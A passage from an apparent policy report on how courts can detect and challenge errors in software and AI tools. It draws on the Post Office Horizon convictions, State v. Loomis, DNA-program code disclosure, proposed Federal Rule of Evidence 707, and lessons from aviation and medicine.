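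Planting known errors in drafts is the most direct way to find out whether review works, though it would not by itself make a reviewer independent. A supervisor inserts mistakes into drafts based on closed case files and mixes them with the reviewer's practice work, so that no planted error can reach a real order. Reviewers should know that the test exists but not which drafts contain errors. The mistakes should include a repealed rule and an omitted exception as well as an invented citation, because the citation is much easier to catch.

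A small test gives only a rough estimate of a clerk's detection rate. If a clerk catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. Several clerks can pool their results, with separate totals for routine and unusual cases. The test also needs drafts without errors, because a reviewer who rejected every draft would have a perfect detection rate.

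## Challenging a machine's output in a case

When a court's reviewers miss a mistake, the person it harms has to find it and convince a judge. The mistake may be in a risk score, a DNA statistic, or a computer record showing that money is missing. The person may know the result is wrong, but someone else usually holds the documents that could prove it.

### What a challenge needs

1. Notice that somebody used a tool. A risk score usually appears in the papers, but an order drafted with software may carry no sign of it. The judge who issued the Mississippi restraining order took three months to disclose that a clerk had used AI.

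2. The inputs. These are often the easiest thing to obtain, and a warrant that belongs to someone else is the easiest error to prove. With a language model, the inputs include whatever the user typed, which people would often rather keep private. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas case in which an engineer, an expert witness for the manufacturer 3M, had to hand over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history in the middle of his deposition. One request was to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The other side had learned of the chats from five pages buried among 14,000 that arrived the day before.

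3. The version. A vendor can show that today's software works, but that proves little about a result from 2019. This step fails when nobody recorded the version or kept a copy of it.

4. The error history, meaning logs of known faults, complaints and corrections. The tool's owner normally decides what is relevant, and each complainant may think they are the only one. Welfare recipients disputing Robodebt debts had this problem, because the tribunal rulings against the scheme stayed out of public view.

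5. Access to the code, or to a working copy for testing. Vendors often refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, or agree on terms under which an expert can barely work.

6. An expert. Few people outside the vendor understand a specialised program, and a defendant relying on public funding may be unable to pay one of them.

7. A judge willing to hear the challenge. A judge may refuse to order disclosure because the defendant has no evidence of a fault, when the defendant needs the disclosure to find that evidence.

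### How Horizon's errors became convictions

Britain's sub-postmasters, who run local post offices as self-employed contractors, had trouble with most of these steps. From 1999 the Post Office made them keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much money the branch should hold. If it held less, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted the sub-postmaster for theft or false accounting. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, so the supposed victim also investigated the case and decided what evidence to disclose.

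One of Horizon's faults came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington, in Scotland. A sub-postmistress entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not close when she pressed Enter, so she kept pressing it, and Horizon recorded the delivery each time. It counted four deliveries, or £32,000, so her branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

English law made such faults hard to raise in court. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law reform body. Since then, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts have presumed under the common law that a computer worked properly, unless someone produces evidence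 that it did not.

The barrister Paul Marshall calls the repeal a "colossal" error. *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, in Solicitors Journal, quotes his view that the commission wrongly believed that operators cause most computer errors and can see most of them. The Post Office had argued for the repeal in its response to the commission, and it began prosecuting people on Horizon evidence in 2000, the year the repeal took effect.

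In principle, the presumption is fairly weak. The Expert Witness Institute explains that if a defendant shows the software may not have been working correctly, the other side has to prove that it was. But a sub-postmaster's only evidence was usually that the money didn't add up, which the Post Office explained as theft. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office knew of faults a sub-postmaster could not have seen, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

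Even a defendant with an expert could lose without those records. Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, had an expert at her 2010 trial over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more data on Horizon's faults, but the trial went ahead and the jury convicted her. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

The Post Office's usual answer was that Horizon worked well for thousands of branches. Even if true, that could be weak evidence against a particular defendant. Suppose, with made-up figures, that in one year 20 of 10,000 branches have a large shortfall because of theft and another 20 because of a software fault. The software is right about 99.8% of branches, but if the Post Office prosecutes all 40 sub-postmasters, half of the defendants are innocent.

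The number of convictions should also have raised questions. Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, or more than 50 a year, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, or about 8 a year. Better accounting software might have exposed thefts that the old methods missed, but somebody should have checked whether it had before assuming that so many sub-postmasters had turned dishonest.

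### What Bates v Post Office changed

Individual defendants could not get enough access to the Post Office's Horizon system to show what was wrong with it. About 550 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, succeeded by suing together in the High Court with money from a litigation funder. They obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing, so their experts could compare its entries with what had happened in the branches. A former Fujitsu engineer also testified that staff there could change branch accounts remotely.

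In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that faults in the system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing.

Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million resisting the sub-postmasters. The case settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. The challenge needed hundreds of claimants and an outside investor, which someone disputing a single shortfall is unlikely to have.

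In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, holding that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the trials unfair. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest on 24 May 2024. Solicitors Journal counts over 700 wrongful convictions. Mayer Brown's figure is higher, probably because it includes cases that other prosecutors brought.

### The presumption after Horizon

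The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 and closed it that April. In September 2026 the government's website still labelled it a closed call for evidence, the label it uses before a response appears. The ministry had apparently not reached a decision by then, and the law had not changed.

The ministry gave arguments on both sides in its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. It blamed the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and pointed out that no presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. But the presumption of reliability still affects what a party has to produce. A prosecutor who can rely on it may never mention the software's error log, but would have to deal with the log if required to prove that the software was reliable.

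The stronger objection is practical. If prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, trials would take longer and some might collapse over trivial doubts. A fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents, and many rape cases depend on messages from a phone. The ministry therefore suggests treating software-generated evidence differently from evidence that a device merely records. Evidence from Horizon would be hard to classify because the system recorded what a clerk had entered and then calculated a balance from it.

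Academics from the Probable Futures project want to put the burden of proving reliability on prosecutors and software developers. In 2020, Marshall and colleagues proposed a cheaper, two-stage procedure. The prosecution would first disclose known faults, audits and records of changes, and would have to prove reliability only if these raised a real doubt. This seems better because it gives defendants the software's error history without requiring prosecutors to prove the software reliable every time they use a text message as evidence.

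Restoring section 69 alone might achieve little. In *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, Flinders (2026) reports on a continuing dispute over convictions that relied on Capture, an earlier accounting program that Post Office branches used in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. If those convictions were wrong too, the old rule did not prevent them, perhaps because courts treated it as a formality to prove that a computer was working.

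### What the Wisconsin court allowed in State v. Loomis

American defendants have also argued that secret software denies them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes someone's liberty. The best-known case began in 2013, when police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, connected Eric Loomis with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

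Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the developer kept the weights secret. He also objected that the score was based on how groups behave, although he had a right to an individualized sentence, and that it took his sex into account. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, that the judge had other information about him, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate.

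The first part of that answer covers only the inputs. Loomis could have found a conviction that belonged to someone else, but not a weight that exaggerated the effect of his age. He also could not tell whether the formula suited people in Wisconsin.

The court did limit how judges use the scores. Judges may consider a score when deciding, for example, whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community, but it must not be the deciding factor. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

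Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation for Wisconsin;
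- its developers did not design it for sentencing, but for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

These warnings are accurate and better than silence, but they don't answer Loomis's objection. They are the same for every defendant, so they can't show a judge whether a particular score is too high or too low. A judge who reads that nobody has validated the tool locally has good reason to ignore the score, but no way to work out how much less weight to give it. The research on miscalculated sentencing guidelines also suggests that judges are influenced by numbers they have reason to discount.

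Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The court had turned down the developer's request to file a brief. Still, a successful challenge might not have shortened Loomis's time in prison, because the sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, though that kind of assurance is hard to test. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

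### What source code revealed about a DNA program

Defendants in New York spent years asking to see the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that the city's medical examiner had built to interpret mixed DNA samples. The examiner's lab used it in more than 1,300 criminal cases. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge, ordered the city to give the code to the defence in a gun case against Kevin Johnson. A protective order limited who could see the code and what they could do with it.

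The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes dropped part of the DNA data before calculating its result. The lab had not disclosed this function. Caproni later lifted the protective order at ProPublica's request, so anyone could study the code.

In *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Jeanna Matthews and colleagues then measured the function's effect on the lab's own validation samples. The function dropped data in 104 of 439 samples (24%) and skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. Many of the shifts could have been too small to matter, so the 24% is not a rate of false implication. But any skew in that direction favours the prosecution, and a defendant without access to the code had no reason to suspect it.

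### Trade secrecy and independent testing

Developers have a reasonable commercial interest in secrecy, because a rival who sees the code can copy years of work. That interest is weaker for a city laboratory than for a company. Even for a company, a protective order can keep the code from competitors while an expert examines it. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites the law professor Rebecca Wexler, who argues that extending a trade-secret privilege from civil to criminal cases is "both harmful and unnecessary". It also describes *Flores v. Stanford*, a New York parole case in which an expert examined COMPAS under strict confidentiality terms set by its owners.

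Wexler's argument is stronger when someone could go to prison. A company that sells software for use in prosecutions can include the cost of occasional inspections in its price, but a defendant cannot avoid the software.

Vendors also argue that reading the code is impractical. In a New Jersey murder case, the developer of another DNA program, TrueAllele, estimated that reading its 170,000 lines of code would take about eight and a half years. An appeals court ordered disclosure anyway in 2021. An expert would seldom need to read every line, since they can start with the functions that produced the disputed result.

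Instead of reviewing the code, independent experts can be allowed to test the program. This works best if they choose the cases themselves, include unusual ones, run the same version that produced the disputed result, and can publish their findings without the vendor's consent. Such tests measure how often the program is wrong, which reading the code alone may not show.

Rare faults can escape even a large test. If a fault corrupts one transaction in 100,000, a test of 10,000 transactions has about a 90% chance of missing it. A network that handles five million transactions a day would still produce about 50 corrupted ones daily. Testing Horizon also would not have revealed that someone at Fujitsu had changed a particular branch's accounts, because finding that out required access logs.

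How far testing can replace access to the code depends on the tool. For accounting and DNA software, a defendant may need both, as in New York, where researchers learned from the code what to test. For a simple risk score, the list of weights and a local validation should be enough. Reading a language model's code reveals almost nothing about why it gave a particular answer, so saved requests and repeated runs of the same version are much more useful.

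### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts test expert testimony for reliability. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. But according to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party that offers a program's output through a technician who merely ran the program usually has to show only that the output is relevant and authentic.

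Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same four requirements to machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The federal advisory committee on evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for public comment, with the Department of Justice opposed.

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, counts 59 written comments on the rule by the deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, and Caproni is now a member.

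The Department of Justice argued that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts and that, if they did, judges could deal with it under existing rules. Nicole Owens, a federal defender, replied that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that analyses the copy to infer relationships between people. Professor Andrea Roth told the committee that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through a lay witness without any test of reliability.

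Other critics thought the rule covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated", read literally, includes a computer printout. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports concerns about location data and surveillance footage. It also reports a concern that the cost of experts would favour richer parties. Some defenders of strict standards worried instead that the rule would encourage people to offer AI output without an expert.

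The committee responded with a new draft in May 2026. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

The draft's explanatory note is particularly useful on brittleness. It tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether the output can be reproduced, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. A defence lawyer could raise the same questions with a judge now, without waiting for the rule.

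The committee did not send the new draft out for comment, and in May Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. At expert panels in Boston on 15 October, speakers struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

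Even if it took effect, Rule 707 would not cover some of the most serious cases. Federal evidence rules mostly do not apply to bail or sentencing, so a federal defendant in Loomis's position could not invoke it. The new draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which probably excludes accounting software like Horizon.

Ontario's proposed civil rules would first require a party offering AI-generated evidence to identify the system and disclose its training methods and the prompts entered into it, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The Toronto Lawyers' Association thinks existing rules can cover such evidence. In November 2026, the proposals were still awaiting the attorney general's approval. Automatic disclosure may help a party with little money more than a strict reliability test would,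 because it provides material for a challenge before they have to pay an expert.

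## How aviation and medicine deal with the same failures

A person who successfully challenges a machine's output usually corrects only their own case, as happened to welfare recipients who appealed against Robodebt debts. Aviation and medicine have put more effort into correcting a faulty tool for everyone who depends on it. Their record is mixed, but their failures are better documented than most court failures.

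### When a tool meets new conditions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. The Epic Sepsis Model comes with patient-record software from the American company Epic Systems. It scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the risk is high. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

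Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, cite earlier research on inpatients in which only 12% of the model's alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for every correct alert.

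Epic had not miscalculated, but one of the researchers explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The first version of the tool also counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

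The Epic sepsis model's results also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

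Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The third row of the table gives the alert threshold each health system would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

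| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These AUCs are close to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported for the new version. The old version's AUCs at the same sites were 0.65 to 0.84. But if Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A court that adopts another county's cut-off for a risk score could likewise miss many of the cases it means to flag.

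The study probably overstates somewhat how well the new version performs. All four health systems had retrained the model first, so the results do not cover hospitals that skip this step. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A case counted as sepsis only if doctors had ordered tests and antibiotics, so an alert could help prompt the orders that made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes this less of a worry.

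In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version. Even after a tool's failure is published, the tool stays in use unless someone is responsible for removing it.

Aviation had a similar gap between test conditions and real ones. Airliners measure their speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority (BEA), found that most reported losses of speed readings in cruise had happened outside the conditions that the certification rules covered. The probes on the Air France jet that crashed that day exceeded the certification standard but probably still filled with ice crystals.

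### Taking over when the automation stops

Long before that accident, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a human backup may fail. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

The skills needed to take over from an automated system fade when the operator doesn't use them. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm does not have that time.

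Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also describes it as "an impossible task" for an operator to recognise bad decisions by a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator.

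She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The paper is mainly an argument about industrial plants, with some examples from aviation, and does not measure how often takeovers fail. A review about 30 years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

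Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when, at 2:10:05, its speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and the two copilots at the controls had received no in-flight training at high altitude in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up sharply. In less than a minute the aircraft was outside its safe flying limits, and it stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

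The original fault made the left-hand display show the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand display for 61 seconds at most. According to the BEA, the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their speed readings.

They also never identified the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning later became misleading. Whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the aircraft's computers rejected the sensor readings of the wing's angle, which silenced the warning while the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot appears to have reacted by raising the nose.

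Airbus, Air France and the regulators already knew that the probes could ice up. They thought the written procedure kept the risk under control, although crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply it. Because those flights had ended safely, nobody treated the crews' omissions as a danger in themselves. Air France fitted new probes to the first of its aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

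Judges rarely have to take over from software within four minutes. A clerk who doubts a draft can start again, so sudden handovers matter less in court than the problems of attention and practice that Bainbridge describes. The exception is a court that has cut staff because the software saves time, and then needs them when the software fails.

### One bad input behind several checks

The Boeing 737 MAX had a simpler fault with worse consequences. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the wing's angle to the airflow, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, the software pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it.

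On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, an automated system on the Boeing 737 MAX called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of false readings from one sensor. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and respond with an existing procedure, and the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. A warning that the plane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft, because Boeing's software had mistakenly tied it to an optional display.

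Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too steep, and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator.

A second sensor helps only if the two are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both will be wrong on one flight in 100 million. If the same cause always makes both fail, both will be wrong on one flight in 10,000, and the second sensor adds nothing. Flight 447 had three sources of speed readings, but ice affected all of them.

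Courts can easily mistake repeated use of one input for independent agreement. A pretrial officer may recommend detention, a prosecutor may ask for it and a judge may find it reasonable, all relying on the same risk score. If that score counted someone else's warrant against the defendant, the court has only one piece of evidence, and it is wrong. An independent check has to start from a different source, such as the court's own record of the warrant.

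### Whether doctors lose skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who began using such software for some of their patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often these doctors found at least one adenoma in colonoscopies performed without the software. They did so in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

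That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had recorded. But they did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons the records did not show, or the season may have made a difference.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

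| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using the software. From the first period to the last, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The two studies are consistent with each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when they performed the unassisted colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their trial also counted only larger growths and was too small to rule out a meaningful decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study.

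Training with AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had trained with AI later performed better on some measures of quality. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so the evidence is weak.

Most courts would resemble the Polish centres, because clerks would use a drafting tool on some cases and work without it on others. They might therefore become less careful on the cases they handle alone, but the medical evidence is too limited to assume they would. Searching a video for growths is also very different from legal research. A court could test this by having clerks research a few closed cases before the tool is introduced, then comparable cases without it at intervals afterwards. Bainbridge proposed something similar for plant operators,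 who would take manual control for a short period in each shift.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. New clerks may likewise be at greater risk than the experienced lawyers who now check machine-drafted orders, because those lawyers learned to find and read cases themselves.

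### Which safeguards courts already have

| Safeguard in aviation | Nearest equivalent in courts |
|---|---|
| A regulator certifies an aircraft design before airlines use it | Usually none for risk scores or drafting tools, though a judge may examine a tool's reliability if a party offers its output as evidence |
| Staff report mistakes without being punished for them | No general system |
| A separate body investigates accidents | Appeals, and occasionally a public inquiry |
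| Pilots practise emergencies in a simulator | Training courses, which seldom use planted errors |
| Pilots regularly have to pass new tests | None for judges |

Medicine's protections are less complete than aviation's. Wong and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Certification also has limits, since the FAA certified the 737 MAX with the original MCAS.

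Reporting without blame is probably the most useful safeguard courts lack. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. A court clerk who finds an invented citation just before a judge signs an order has no comparable place to report it, so other courts using the same product never hear of it.

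A reporting system still depends on what people write. The BEA found that crews had often described incidents too vaguely for anyone to investigate, and that the French regulator received so many reports of varying severity that it struggled to sort them. The aircraft in the Lion Air crash had suffered the same fault on its previous flight. The crew on that flight got the aircraft under control and landed safely, but their report left out important details, and the airline flew the aircraft again the next morning.

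BEA's independent investigations aim only to improve safety, and its recommendations create no presumption of blame. It made 41 recommendations after flight 447, on subjects from pilot training to search and rescue. Criminal courts considered blame separately. In April 2023 a lower court cleared Airbus and Air France because it found careless errors but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court's finding that they were "solely and entirely responsible". Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

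In the Mississippi case, by contrast, nobody outside Judge Wingate's chambers seems to have investigated how the false text got into his order. The Fifth Circuit relied on his account. An appeals court has to decide whether a ruling can stand, and it has little reason to find out what a clerk typed into Perplexity or why the usual checks did not happen. Royal commissions and public inquiries can investigate such questions, as Australia's did for Robodebt, but governments tend to set them up only after years of harm.

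Recurrent testing is harder to transfer to courts. A government that could retest judges and remove those who failed could also put pressure on judges it disliked. China's FaXin system, which reports on judges who disagree with it, has a milder form of this problem. Courts could avoid it by testing clerks and software, and by letting judges take practice tests whose results only they see.

Even in aviation, observation often misses normal behaviour. French inspectors checked about 80 of Air France's 350,000 flights a year, and the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, notes that crews knew what the inspectors expected. Planting errors in a reviewer's practice work would avoid this problem.

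### How far the comparison holds

Courts have some protections that a cockpit lacks. They usually have time to think, opposing sides look for weaknesses in each other's arguments, and a judge must give reasons that a higher court can review. Opposing lawyers caught the false material in New Jersey and Mississippi. These protections are a fair reason not to copy aviation's rules wholesale, especially for a dispute between two well-funded companies.

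But they depend on somebody noticing the mistake and being able to act on it. After a plane crash, everyone knows something has gone wrong, even if the cause remains in dispute for 17 years. A wrong judgment looks like any other, and Horizon convictions stood for up to two decades. Even a litigant who spots the mistake may not be able to afford an appeal.

Courts cannot observe some of a risk score's errors. Suppose a county jails 100 people because of high scores, although 60 of them would have attended every hearing. It releases another 100 with low scores, and 10 of them miss court. A log of the tool's visible mistakes would include the 10 missed hearings but none of the 60 needless detentions. An official who tried to learn from that log would probably make the tool stricter, and the county would then jail even more people who would have attended. Aviation-style incident reports could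 therefore make a risk score worse unless the court also estimates what the people it detained would have done if released.

Judges and parties may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Pilots and passengers both want to land safely, whereas the two sides in a lawsuit want opposite results. An error rate means little when experienced judges disagree about the right answer, as they did in the 500 appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used. Aviation's methods suit questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether a case exists, which version of a statute applied or whether a warrant belongs to the defendant, but not questions of judgment, such as how much leniency a 19-year-old deserves.

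Courts could adopt several methods from aviation and medicine with little change. They can test a tool on their own cases, set their own cut-offs, and check important inputs against a separate source. They can also have staff practise without the tool and ask someone outside the judge's chambers to investigate serious errors. When one court finds a fault, every court using the same version should hear about it, just as an order from an aviation regulator applies to every aircraft with the faulty part.

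Confidential reporting needs a bigger change to work in courts. An airline can learn from a near miss without telling the passengers, who landed safely. If a court discovers that a false quotation or a miscalculated score affected a decision, it has to tell the parties so that they can ask for a correction. The court should still protect the clerk who reported the error from punishment.

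## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing a tool

Learning about a fault does a court little good unless somebody has the authority to switch the tool off. Choosing that person is easier before the tool arrives, because afterwards staff depend on it and whoever bought it has a reason to defend it. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends giving oversight to an identifiable person, called an AI governance officer. In a court, this officer should preferably not be the person who chose the tool.

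### Defining the task and the alternative

The administrator should first describe the task narrowly enough that someone could tell whether an output is right. "Check whether the papers in an undefended debt claim meet these seven legal requirements" is specific enough, while "help with debt cases" is too vague. The specific description also makes clear whom each kind of mistake would harm. If the tool rejects complete papers, the claimant, often a company with lawyers, files again and loses a few weeks. If it passes defective papers, someone who never came to court may have to pay a debt that nobody proved, and that person is unlikely to discover the mistake. A court might reasonably accept several wrongly rejected claims to avoid one wrongly passed, and it should write down how many before it sees any results.

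The tool then has to beat current practice, which may be poor. In the Los Angeles audit of default judgments, 4% of the judgments the court granted after manual review had a major defect. A tool that cut that rate to 2% would be an improvement, even though it would still miss some defects. But the administrator should also find out what cheaper remedies would cost, such as a better checklist or another attorney.

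### A pilot that affects no cases

In a pilot that does not affect cases, the tool processes real files while staff decide the cases as usual without seeing its output. According to aicounsel's *Oyez Oyez AI*, Arizona amended its court rules in 2025 to allow this kind of "non-production use" of AI for testing.

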